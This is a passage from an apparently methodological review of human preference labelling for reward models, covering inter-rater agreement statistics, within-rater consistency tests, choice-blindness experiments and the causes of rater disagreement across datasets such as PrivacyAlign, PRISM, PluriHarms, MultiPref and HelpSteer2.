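| Tamber and colleagues | Messages with private details | 2–6 per pair | 78.1%, κ 0.606 |
| Wang, Yuan and colleagues | Research proposals | 3 students | α 0.238 |

The projects measured agreement on different problems, so this would not be a ranking of datasets or raters even if every project had used the same statistic.

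Some pairs are harder to judge than others. Lv and colleagues discarded weak reports and kept the two best for each query, because a model learns little from a pair with an obvious winner. This selection lowers agreement. For PrivacyAlign, Tamber and colleagues instead kept a pair only if most of three language models agreed on which message was better, which probably removed many pairs that were hard to judge. Agreement also varies by subject. Lv and colleagues' kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation but 0.348 for the arts, so a dataset with more legal questions would show higher agreement from the same experts.

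Filtering after labelling has a more direct effect. If Lv and colleagues had kept only the unanimous pairs, they could have reported a kappa of 1 without any change in how the experts judged. But if every pair divided opinion to the same degree, 71.4% agreement would imply that about 83% of experts favour the more popular report in each pair. A fourth expert would then agree with the unanimous labels only about 82% of the time. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out samples with high disagreement, but the 0.389 in the table comes from all the samples. That is less than half the filtered figure for HelpSteer3-Preference. The two datasets also used different prompts and answer formats, so filtering may not explain the whole gap.

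Agreement can also depend on who the raters are. Tamber and colleagues recruited only graduates who were fluent in English and had a 99% approval rate on earlier tasks, and removed people who gave poor explanations. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gives some idea of how much recruitment can matter, though it covers text coding rather than preferences. Across material from 14 papers, the average alpha with three other human coders was 0.199 for crowdworkers and 0.329 for language models. If a project replaced its crowdworkers with people who resembled those coders, its agreement would probably rise even if nothing else changed.

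The PrivacyAlign figures may also be higher because raters could revise their labels after reading the machine's comparison.

### The customary cut-offs

Researchers often translate kappa into words. The usual scale comes from Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977):

| Kappa | Landis and Koch's term |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0–0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
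| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary. The same labels can also fall in different bands depending on how agreement is calculated. In the example with 100 pairs, agreement is "moderate" if a tie is a separate label and "substantial" with quadratic weights. Sampling error can also change the band. With ties as a separate label, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.39 to 0.67, which includes values in three bands.

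Describing agreement with words like "substantial" can also suggest more than the labels support. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* takes "substantial" agreement as evidence that its comparisons are objectively decidable and not a matter of taste. But its raters followed a protocol for comparing responses on four specified points, so high agreement shows only that they could apply the protocol consistently.

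A developer usually wants to know whether the labels are reliable enough for a particular use. If kappa is roughly the correlation between two raters, the Spearman–Brown formula from psychology estimates how well the average of n raters would correlate with the average of n others:

reliability = nκ / (1 + (n − 1)κ)

With a kappa of 0.428, three raters give a reliability of 0.69, and it takes six to reach 0.8. Reaching 0.8 takes three raters with a kappa of 0.606 and 13 with a kappa of 0.238. These numbers are rough and assume that raters err independently and that disagreement is noise. But a developer can use them to work out the cost of adding, say, three raters per pair, which isn't possible when agreement is only described as "moderate".

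### Does human agreement cap a model's accuracy?

Experts agree on 71.4% of pairs, which Lv and colleagues call "a practical upper bound" for any model trained on the labels. Their own model picks the experts' preferred report in 65.68% of held-out pairs. They conclude that it has closed most of the gap to that bound and that its remaining errors come largely from ambiguous pairs.

The 71.4% figure is how often one expert matches another, but the test measures how often the model matches the majority of three experts. Each expert's labels reflect personal leanings and lapses of attention. A model trained on thousands of labels can learn what most experts prefer without copying any one expert's quirks.

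Let q be the share of experts who prefer the more popular report in a pair. Two experts drawn at random agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². A model that always picks the popular report matches a random expert with probability q. The model's advantage is:

q − [q² + (1 − q)²] = (2q − 1)(1 − q)

If q is the share of raters who hold the majority preference, between 0.5 and 1, the best achievable accuracy is higher than human agreement unless opinion is evenly split or everyone agrees, in which case the two are equal.

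How much higher depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. Each column below describes a set of pairs on which two experts agree 71.4% of the time. In the first, experts split 83 to 17 on every pair. In the second, all experts agree on 43% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest.

| | Same split on every pair | Clear pairs and coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts agree | 71% | 71% |
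| Best possible model matches one expert | 83% | 71% |
| Best possible model matches the majority of three | 92% | 71% |
| A fourth expert matches that majority | 78% | 71% |
| Five experts would split three to two | 20% | 36% |

The claimed limit holds only in the second column. In the first, a model with 65.68% accuracy could still gain 26 points. Real data probably lie between the two, but three labels per pair can't show where they lie, because both columns predict unanimous labels on about 57% of pairs. Five labels per pair on a few hundred pairs could, as the last row shows. These conclusions assume that experts judge independently and choose between only two options.

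Some results exceed the supposed cap. The best reward model that Tamber and colleagues trained predicted the human preference on 83.0% of 200 test pairs, compared with 78.1% agreement between raters across the dataset. With so few pairs, the 95% interval is about 77% to 88%, so this result is only suggestive. In the dementia-care comparisons, a language model's labels matched the human majority with a kappa of 0.64, while the kappa between raters was 0.52.

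Wang, Yuan and colleagues found that their LLM judge agreed with the student majority on 34 of 39 pairs (87.2%), even though the students' alpha was only 0.238. However, this comparison left out the hard cases. Of the 90 pairs the students had labelled, it included only the 39 on which the judge gave the same verdict in both presentation orders and the students reached a decisive majority. High accuracy on those pairs is compatible with a low ceiling on accuracy across all 90.

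Agreeing with raters more often than they agree with each other can also mean very little. A program that never marked an omission in PrivacyAlign would match an individual rater's label 83.5% of the time, while raters matched each other 75.8% of the time, but its kappa would be 0. The same caution applies to *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, where a language model's labels agreed with those of three experts 95.7% of the time and the experts agreed with each other 92.6% of the time. Most of the labels in that task were "correct", so a program could score well by favouring that answer.

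A fairer test of whether a model does as well as a person is to hold out one rater and score both that rater and the model against the majority label of the other raters.

### What to report

A reader needs the following to interpret an agreement figure:

- **Raw and corrected agreement, with the share of each label.** Anyone can then recalculate chance agreement. If one label is rare, agreement on that label should appear separately.
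- **An interval.** Lv and colleagues give 0.412 to 0.444 for their Fleiss' kappa. The usual method is to resample the items many times and recalculate. Judgments that belong together should stay together: *PairPref* has two situations in each test pair, so its intervals come from resampling whole pairs.
- **The treatment of ties.** This includes whether raters could declare one, whether it counted as a separate label or a midpoint, and how many pairs were left out because of it.
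- **Agreement before filtering.** A figure for the released data is useful as well, beside the number of pairs and raters removed and the reason.
- **Who the raters were and what they saw.** The report should give the number of raters per pair, how the project recruited them, and whether they worked separately. If they saw a machine suggestion, it should give agreement for their first answers or for a group who didn't see it.

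For the 100 invented pairs, a sufficient report could be: "Two raters labelled 100 pairs separately, with no machine suggestions. They agreed on 70% and chose opposite winners on 10%. Each chose A for 40%, B for 40% and a tie for 20%. Cohen's kappa, with ties as a separate label, was 0.53 (95% interval 0.39 to 0.67). We removed no pairs."

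## Testing whether a rater agrees with himself

When two raters choose different responses, they may have different preferences, or one of them may be inconsistent and would choose differently tomorrow. Agreement statistics can't distinguish these explanations if each rater judges each pair only once. A developer also has to measure within-rater consistency, which is how often a rater gives the same label when shown the same pair, or an equivalent one, again.

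### Four tests of consistency

| Test | What the rater judges | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | The same pair, later | A weak or missing preference, or a change of mind |
| Reversed order | The same pair with left and right swapped | A habit of favouring one position |
| Rewording | The same item or question in other words | A judgment that depends on the wording |
| Cycles | A against B, B against C, and A against C | Guesswork, or criteria that shift between pairs |

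The most direct test is to have a rater judge the same item twice, but the result depends on the time between the judgments. Raters may remember their first answer after a few minutes, and they may have changed their minds for good reasons after a few weeks. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend putting at least 20 other items between the two judgments, and preferably a break between sessions.

Repeating a pair in the same order can't reveal a rater's habit of favouring one side. Suppose a rater has a real preference on 60% of pairs and picks the left-hand response on the rest. He will repeat every choice if the order stays the same, but only 60% of them if the responses are swapped. A rater who chooses at random on the other 40% will repeat about 80% of his choices in either case. A developer therefore needs repeats in both orders to distinguish a preference for one side from random choice.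 *Aligning to Illusions* cites a 1977 experiment with four identical pairs of stockings, in which people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one and none of them mentioned position as a reason.

A rewording test needs two versions of a question that mean the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as a fair pair. They reject "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" because the second adds a criterion, so a consistent rater could answer the two differently.

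A rater's preferences form a cycle if he prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No reward model can reproduce all three choices, because A would need a higher score than itself. In *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, Amidei (2020) proposed looking for cycles as a cheaper alternative to repeats, because no one has to judge the same pair twice.

Checking for cycles is a weak test, though. Three forced choices have eight possible outcomes, and only two of these are cycles, so someone who answers at random avoids a cycle 75% of the time. Amidei therefore considers the test unsuitable for forced choices. It works better when raters can declare ties, since random answers are then free of contradictions only 48% of the time.

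Suppose a rater prefers A to B and B to C, and each of his forced choices matches that order 80% of the time. The chance that his three choices form a cycle is (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 16%, compared with 25% for a rater who guesses every time. In 20 sets of three responses, that means about three cycles instead of five, a difference too small to show who is guessing.

A steady rater can also produce cycles. Suppose three responses rank A, B, C on accuracy, B, C, A on clarity and C, A, B on tone. A rater who picks whichever response wins on two of the three criteria will choose A over B, B over C and C over A every time, and so pass a repeat test perfectly. Amidei accepts that the method suits specific criteria better than general ones such as overall quality, which is what many preference labels record.

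A rater who always picks the longer response can pass all four tests, because they measure reliability and not validity.

### Repeating choices after three days

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that widely used preference datasets rarely contain repeated items, so the small three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is valuable. Its participants compared pairs of responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. In each pair, a model had used personal details about the participant to write only one of the two responses.

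| First preference | Same response preferred again | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41–74% |
| Strong | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60–84% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57–77% |

These intervals assume the 75 comparisons are independent, but only ten people made them, so the real uncertainty is larger. The gap between strong and slight preferences is 15 points, with an interval from about −7 to 37. Strong preferences are probably steadier, but this retest doesn't establish that. The researchers still relied on the difference when they decided to test their reward model only on strong preferences.

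The 68% figure may also understate how consistent the participants were. They could answer "about the same", and a tie on the second occasion counted as a failure to repeat, even though moving from "slightly better" to "about the same" is a much smaller change than reversing a preference. In the main dataset, 18% of judgments were ties. If the repeats had the same share, ties would account for more than half of the 24 failures, and only about ten participants would have reversed their choice.

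### What a 68% repeat rate implies

Leave ties aside, and suppose that a rater has a usual choice on every pair and makes it 80% of the time. Two answers match if both are the usual choice or neither is:

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.64 + 0.04 = 68%

A repeat rate of 68% is therefore compatible with labels that match the rater's usual choice 80% of the time. If r is the repeat rate, the share of labels that match the usual choice is (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2. This gives about 85% for the strong preferences in the retest and 71% for the slight ones.

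The same calculation applies to two raters with identical tastes. If each makes the usual choice 80% of the time, they agree with each other on 68% of pairs. Their disagreement on the other 32% comes from inconsistency in each rater's choices rather than a difference of opinion.

A repeat rate can also help separate noise from differences in taste. Suppose two raters each make their usual choice 80% of the time, independently of each other. They agree 68% of the time on pairs where their usual choices match (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and 32% of the time where those choices differ (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8). If d is the share of pairs on which their usual choices differ, their overall agreement is 0.68 − 0.36d. If they agree on 60% of pairs overall, d is about 22%, so their tastes differ on far fewer pairs than the 40% on which they disagreed. The raters in PrivacyAlign agreed on 78.1%, which is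 more than the 68% this model allows for identical tastes, so they must have been steadier than 80% or had easier pairs.

The 80% figure holds only if the rater is equally consistent on every pair. A rater who is certain about 36% of pairs and chooses at random on the other 64% would also repeat 68% of his choices. Taking the majority of three answers would recover the equally consistent rater's usual choice about 90% of the time, but it wouldn't help with pairs answered at random, because they have no usual choice. Telling these raters apart takes at least four answers to the same pair.

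### Steadier judgments of similarity

People can be more consistent when they judge something other than their preferences. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated how alike pairs of responses were on a five-point scale. They judged overall similarity first and, a day later, similarity of meaning and of form. In each round, every rater saw three pairs again, at least 12 items later, with the responses in the opposite order.

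| Similarity | Same rater, exact repeat | Same rater, within one point | Two raters, within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 16 of 24 (67%) | 24 of 24 | 78.1% |
| Form | 18 of 24 (75%) | 24 of 24 | 84.1% |
| Meaning | 19 of 24 (79%) | 24 of 24 | 81.5% |

Repeating one of five grades exactly is harder than preferring the same response twice, so these raters look considerably more consistent than those in the three-day retest. But they repeated their judgments within a single sitting, when they could more easily remember their first answers. Reversing the order also shouldn't matter much for similarity, which is symmetric. With only 24 repeats, the margins of error are wide, about 60% to 91% for meaning.

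No rater in the study changed a score by more than a point when rating the same pair again, yet two different raters were more than a point apart on 18.5% of their judgments of meaning. This suggests that the raters had steady but different ideas of when two texts mean the same thing. A reader who saw only the rate of agreement between raters couldn't have told this apart from carelessness.

### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

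Survey researchers have known about this problem for decades. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by Converse, who found that people's answers to some political questions correlated poorly with their own answers months later. Many respondents apparently had no opinion but gave an answer anyway, called a non-attitude, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can dramatically change the distribution of answers, which is another reason to let preference raters declare a tie.

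Someone with a constructed preference weighs real considerations, but which ones come to mind depends on the question. In experiments from 1971 that Ghafouri and colleagues cite, people chose A over B in a direct comparison but gave B the higher score. A similar effect may explain part of the mismatch that Dsouza and Kovatchev found between comparisons and scores.

Ghafouri and colleagues sort labels into four types and recommend a different treatment for each. Their examples come from PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. In each example, one rater gave different scores to the same response.

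| Type | Example | Scores | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A correct answer about whether one can bury a geocache | 89, 15 | Exclude, or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Improve the question, and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | A response that only repeats the user's words | 47, 1 | Fix the form, or screen raters |
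| Genuine preference, not yet settled | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 | Use for training |

A non-attitude contributes only noise, but an unstable answer can also come from a weak preference, which does contain information. Someone who picks A over B 75% of the time has such a preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on it can be defensible.

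It is much harder to tell which type a particular label belongs to. Two conflicting scores look the same whether the rater had no view or saw the response differently each time, so Ghafouri and colleagues classified the conflicts mainly by content. They reasoned that nobody could have a stable preference about a routine greeting, and classed all 18 conflicts over greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. Much of the close match between content and type, which they offer as evidence for the taxonomy, therefore follows from how they sorted the conflicts.

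The researchers selected 44 cases in which a rater had given the same response scores at least 15 points apart, and classified 25 of them (57%) as non-attitudes. The 57% applies only to these conflicts, not to preference labels in general. To estimate how common non-attitudes are overall, the researchers would also need the exact repeats that raters scored consistently.

### How often scores conflict

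The 44 cases came from a wider search through PRISM and PluriHarms. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used a program to find similar prompts and counted a conflict when one rater's two scores differed by 15 points or more. They found conflicts in 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%).

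Many of these conflicts weren't contradictions. The program matched prompts, and in 71 of the 136 PRISM conflicts the rater hadn't scored identical prompts and responses. Raters are supposed to give different scores to answers that differ in quality. An appendix to the study gives a conflict rate of 54.9% for a much larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold. There, the rate was almost the same for loosely similar prompts (54.0%) as for identical ones (54.8%). Conflicts should become rarer as the items become more alike, so differences between the responses probably account for many of them.

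In PluriHarms, the 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and some of these pairs should have received different scores. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept no more than two. In one pair, the first prompt asks how a middle school records grades, and the second asks what personal details it records about pupils. The average harm score rose from 28 to 51, which seems reasonable.

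Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of the seven pairs. By the definitions in their appendix, a rater gave a clearly higher score to the prompt that the researchers also considered more harmful in about 106 of the 240 conflicts.

The three remaining pairs, which the researchers judged equivalent, provide better evidence. On these, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The average scores for these two prompts were 80 and 65, so the wording seems to have shifted many raters' scores in the same direction. But some raters may have seen a real difference between the prompts, since a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

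The 15-point threshold also affects the result. Ghafouri and colleagues chose it because it is roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's scores. In a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, about a third of values lie more than one standard deviation from zero, so a threshold set this way will label roughly a third of pairs as conflicts, however steady the raters are.

On the equivalent pairs, 29.2% of differences exceeded 15 points. Normally distributed random errors with a standard deviation of about 10 points in each score could produce that. But the same errors would push only about 3.5% of differences past 30 points, and the actual figure was 16.7%. Ordinary imprecision can therefore explain the smaller conflicts but not the large swings.

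Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, but the survey adds little. The average shift between two wordings was 17.7 points, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that only about 13% of participants, or two people, moved by 15 points or more on either pair.

### Less room to vary at the top of the scale

The earlier finding that less consistent raters judged prompts about 13 points less harmful is based on consistency within a theme, not on repeated ratings of the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or child harm. For each rater, they divided the variance of the scores within a theme by the average variance of equally large random sets of that rater's scores. A low ratio counted as consistent.

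But prompts on one theme can range from harmless to dangerous, and a careful rater should score them differently. A rater who gave 90 to every prompt about privacy would have a ratio of zero on that theme and look perfectly consistent.

Raters who score near the top of the scale also have less room to vary, and dividing by the random sets doesn't fully correct for this. For example, two raters might rank ten prompts identically and never change their minds, but one adds 30 points to every score, up to the maximum of 100.

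| Rater | Five prompts on the theme | Five other prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 0.27 |
| Severe | 80, 90, 100, 100, 100 | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 0.12 |

The severe rater appears more than twice as consistent only because three scores have reached the ceiling. In PluriHarms, raters with lower ratios gave higher average harm scores (the correlation was −0.65). The ceiling would produce this pattern if most themes consisted mainly of harmful prompts. Repeating the analysis on themes with scores near the middle of the scale would show how much of the correlation remains.

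Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether age, education, politics or psychological traits predicted the ratio, and found that they explained very little of it, so a developer can't use them to screen out people with high ratios. Differences between themes accounted for about half of the remaining variation in their model, and differences between raters for only about a tenth. The ratio may therefore depend more on the prompts in a theme than on the raters.

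Ghafouri and colleagues claim that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. They repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and labeled the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Keeping only the more consistent half of the raters changed 17 of the 150 labels (11.3%), while keeping only the less consistent half changed 11. The 18.6% apparently adds the two together, so the effect of removing inconsistent raters is 11.3%.

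Even those 17 changes may not be corrections. The consistent half of the raters was also more severe, so its majority would be more likely to call a borderline prompt harmful whether or not that was right. The test also needs a comparison with a randomly chosen half, because a majority vote of five raters can flip by chance on a close question. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering produces a better reward model.

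### Defending a choice one did not make

Some projects ask raters to justify their choices, partly to keep them attentive. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu tested whether raters would notice if the record of their choice was wrong. Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each of them 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. For half of the pairs, participants justified their choice on a new page that normally showed only the response they had chosen. On four of these pages, Wu secretly showed the other response, under a heading that called it the participant's choice.

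Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. One participant had chosen an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. When it was swapped for the other response, which contained factual errors, the participant praised that response for giving "specific and accurate information".

The swap came after participants had seen both responses and clicked on one. An ordinary project would have stored that click, so the experiment doesn't show that 91% of labels are wrong. Missing a swap would make a label wrong only if something had changed the record after the click. Wu also trained reward models on deliberately swapped labels, but that doesn't show how often real records contain such errors.

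What the experiment does cast doubt on is the written justification. Wu had language models sort the 200 justifications, and then checked the results:

| What the participant wrote | Number |
|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the chosen response | 18 |
| Reasons that fitted the response they had really chosen | 69 |
| Reasons that fitted the swapped response | 42 |
| General praise that could fit either | 71 |

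In 42 cases, people gave specific reasons for choosing a response they had just rejected, so a fluent reason isn't good evidence of why a rater made a choice. The 69 justifications in the second row are more reassuring because these people apparently remembered what they had liked, although they didn't object to what was on the screen.

The results also suggest that developers shouldn't rely on raters to catch errors in their own records. But Wu's form made errors unusually hard to catch, because it hid the rejected response and any A or B label. Some participants also noticed more than they reported, since nine people who had objected to none of their swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs, so many pairs may have been close calls, where a swap is easy to overlook.

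A developer who wants useful justifications can keep both responses and the rater's choice on the screen while the rater writes. A form that displays the wrong earlier choice may also distort the rater's later choices. Wu cites experiments in which people who were misinformed about which face they had chosen carried the false preference into later choices. Retests should therefore hide the first answer, as the three-day retest did.

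### Tiredness and distress

A rater's mental state may also make his labels inconsistent. People who have judged a hundred pairs may begin to skim, and people who have read many descriptions of abuse may become upset or numb. Either could plausibly change their labels, but there is little evidence that either does.

Amidei, following the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff, warns that retests lengthen the work and that tired raters may relax their standards, but doesn't measure the effect. Ghafouri and colleagues found almost no relation between their consistency ratio and a rater's past experience of online toxicity, but their model didn't include how raters felt while rating. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm scores, which is a finding about raters' severity rather than their consistency.

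A developer could test for tiredness by placing some repeats early in a session and others late, with 20 items between the first and second showing of each pair. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the repeat rate from 80% to 70% at the usual significance level, the developer would need about 290 repeats at each stage. To test for distress, the developer could randomly assign raters to read many or few disturbing items, then have both groups judge the same neutral pairs twice. Random assignment matters because people who volunteer for disturbing material may differ from those who avoid it.

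Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. This raises the labelling budget by about the same percentage, but gives only a rough estimate of any one rater's consistency. If a rater makes the same choice on 14 of 20 repeats, the 95% interval for his agreement rate is 48% to 85%, which is too wide to justify dismissing anyone. Thirty raters with 20 repeats each supply 600 repeats, enough to estimate the project's overall agreement rate to within about four percentage points if the repeats are independent, or somewhat less precisely if raters differ in consistency.

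## Working out why raters disagree

Consistent raters can still disagree with each other because they read the prompt differently, like different styles, hold different values or know different things. A developer needs to know which of these is the cause, because clarifying the prompt or giving raters more information won't resolve differences in values or taste.

### Sorting a disagreement

Most of the tests below change one thing about the task and check whether the disagreement goes away.

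| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Careless error | Show the same rater the pair again, with the first answer hidden | The rater switches, and calls the first answer a mistake |
| Unclear prompt | Ask each rater to write down what the user wanted | Raters describe different tasks, and agree once the prompt specifies one |
| Differing expertise | Have several specialists judge the pair separately | Specialists agree with each other but not with the other raters |
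| Two acceptable responses | Ask about each response separately: would this do? | Most raters accept both |
| Differing taste | Ask whether the rejected response would suit somebody else | Raters say that it would |
| Differing values | Ask whether the rejected response would suit somebody else | Raters say that nobody should receive it |

Developers should first check for carelessness, unclear prompts and gaps in knowledge, because these can look like differences in values. Suppose raters split over a response that recommends a dose of a medicine. Some seem to value caution and others helpfulness, but the cautious ones may know that the dose is dangerous. Telling the other raters this would probably end the disagreement, but it could anchor them, so separate judgments from specialists are better evidence.

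The tests for taste and values are the weakest, because they rely on what raters say about their own choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, people gave specific reasons for choices they hadn't made. Disagreement over a pair can also have several causes at once. Running every test on every pair would cost too much, but a random sample of 100 pairs that raters disagree on is enough to estimate how common each cause is, to within about 10 percentage points.

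### Causes in two public datasets

Zhang and colleagues sorted disagreements by reading the prompts and responses. They counted a pair as divided if raters chose different winners and at least one rater had more than a slight preference, which was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They developed ten categories of disagreement from 100 divided pairs in each dataset, and three of the researchers then independently categorised 50 new pairs from each.

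| Class | Category | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | Told to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | A numbered list or headings to compare two kinds of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
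| Style | Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | A more or less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | One response rejects physical discipline for pets, the other lists acceptable forms | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | One response says it can't evaluate a garbled sum, the other tries | 4% | 4% |
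| Refusals | Comply or refuse | A request for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | A number theory question answered with the wrong algorithm | 14% | 24% |

Many pairs fall into more than one category, so each column adds up to about 160%. The researchers agreed moderately on the categories, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

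Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from raters' mistakes, but their taxonomy can't establish this. Its "errors" category covers errors in the responses, and the researchers couldn't detect a careless click from the text they read. Inconsistency could also explain many of the divided pairs. If four raters had identical tastes and each made their usual choice 90% of the time, they would still split on 34% of pairs.

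The researchers also didn't apply the categories to pairs on which raters agreed. Most pairs of chatbot responses differ in length, so a difference in length doesn't show why raters disagreed about a particular pair. If verbosity applied to 40% of divided pairs and 40% of agreed ones, it wouldn't explain the disagreement. The refusal categories are more convincing because the two responses take different positions on what a chatbot should do. How often these categories appear depends on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts written to provoke harmful answers, which probably explains why two of the refusal categories are common there and absent from the HelpSteer2 sample.

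### How reward models and LLM judges treated divided pairs

A reward model that could detect when raters were divided over a pair of responses would give the two responses similar scores. Zhang and colleagues found that conventional reward models scored the responses about as far apart on divided pairs as on agreed ones. They then tested whether a small gap between the scores could identify the most sharply divided pairs. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random divided pair as more divisive than a random agreed one. The conventional models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Training on every rater's label instead of the majority label didn't help.

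Results improved with a model that predicts two numbers for each response, an average score and how much raters' scores will vary around it. The model predicted individual preferences as accurately as the best conventional model. It scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2 at identifying pairs that divide raters, which is better than guessing but too low for a developer to rely on.

On MultiPref, an LLM judge named a winner about as often when people were divided (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). On HelpSteer2, it named a winner somewhat less often when people were divided (57.3% compared with 64.6%). Zhang and colleagues think that an ideal judge would call divided pairs ties. That seems too strict, because many divided pairs will be three-to-one splits, and a judge meant to represent the average user should pick the majority's choice.

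Their evidence on which responses judges prefer is more worrying. When people disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply with a request, the judge preferred the response that complied in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. Judges also gave responses that covered several interpretations of an ambiguous prompt an average score of 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for responses that asked the user what they meant. A model deliberately trained to ask would therefore lose points for a policy that many people might support.

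### When several responses are acceptable

Raters who have to choose between two good responses may disagree even though they'd be content with either. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often this might happen by asking people to accept or reject each response instead of choosing a winner. They collected topics from Malaysian online discussions and used a language model to write prompts about religion, language, work and other matters on which Malaysians might reasonably differ. Three models each answered every prompt. Three of the 20 Malaysian participants in the final sample then judged the answers and briefly explained each decision. The instructions allowed them to accept any number of answers, including none.

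On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers each had support from a majority of the three participants. Only 21 prompts had a single such answer. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted an answer that gave pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. Keeping only the most popular answer would discard the second one.

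Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they judged. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support, which is close to the observed 79%. In a stricter test, Chua and colleagues found 23 prompts with several answers that all three participants accepted, but random acceptance would produce about 20. The study therefore doesn't show that participants agreed about which answers were acceptable.

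Individual participants accepted at least two of the three answers 70% of the time. Their written reasons suggest that they thought carefully about many of these decisions.

Chua and colleagues also report that picking one winner per prompt changed which answers looked most popular. The first answer won on 57 prompts and the second on 36, even though participants accepted the second slightly more often overall (220 times versus 212). But 44 prompts had a tie for first place, so the win counts depend heavily on how the researchers broke ties.

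A rater who accepts two responses may still strongly prefer one, and the accept-or-reject format doesn't record that preference. A preference label records which response won, but not whether the other would have been good enough. A developer who asks raters both which response they prefer and whether each is acceptable can separate pairs with two acceptable responses from pairs in which raters reject each other's choice.

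### Who the raters are

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports an early comparison of trained and untrained raters. One group was made up of highly educated internal annotators who had completed several rounds of training, and the other of people hired from the general public. Both judged 209 pairs of responses from Baichuan2-13B, a Chinese language model, on subjects such as general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group saw a difference and the other called the responses equal.

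Yan and colleagues don't report how often two raters in the same group agreed. If two internal raters also agreed on 70% of pairs, training made no visible difference. The comparison also shows little about expertise. Yan and colleagues call the internal raters "domain experts" in the main text, but in the appendix they mention training in annotation, not specialist knowledge of the subjects.

The same paper reports that GPT-4's labels matched the internal group's on 64% of 85 pairs, which the team had picked mainly because the two human groups disagreed about them. GPT-4 matched the external group on only 44% of these pairs, so it agreed more often with the trained internal raters. The paper presents the 64% as worse than the 70% agreement between the human groups, but the 64% comes only from these hard pairs.

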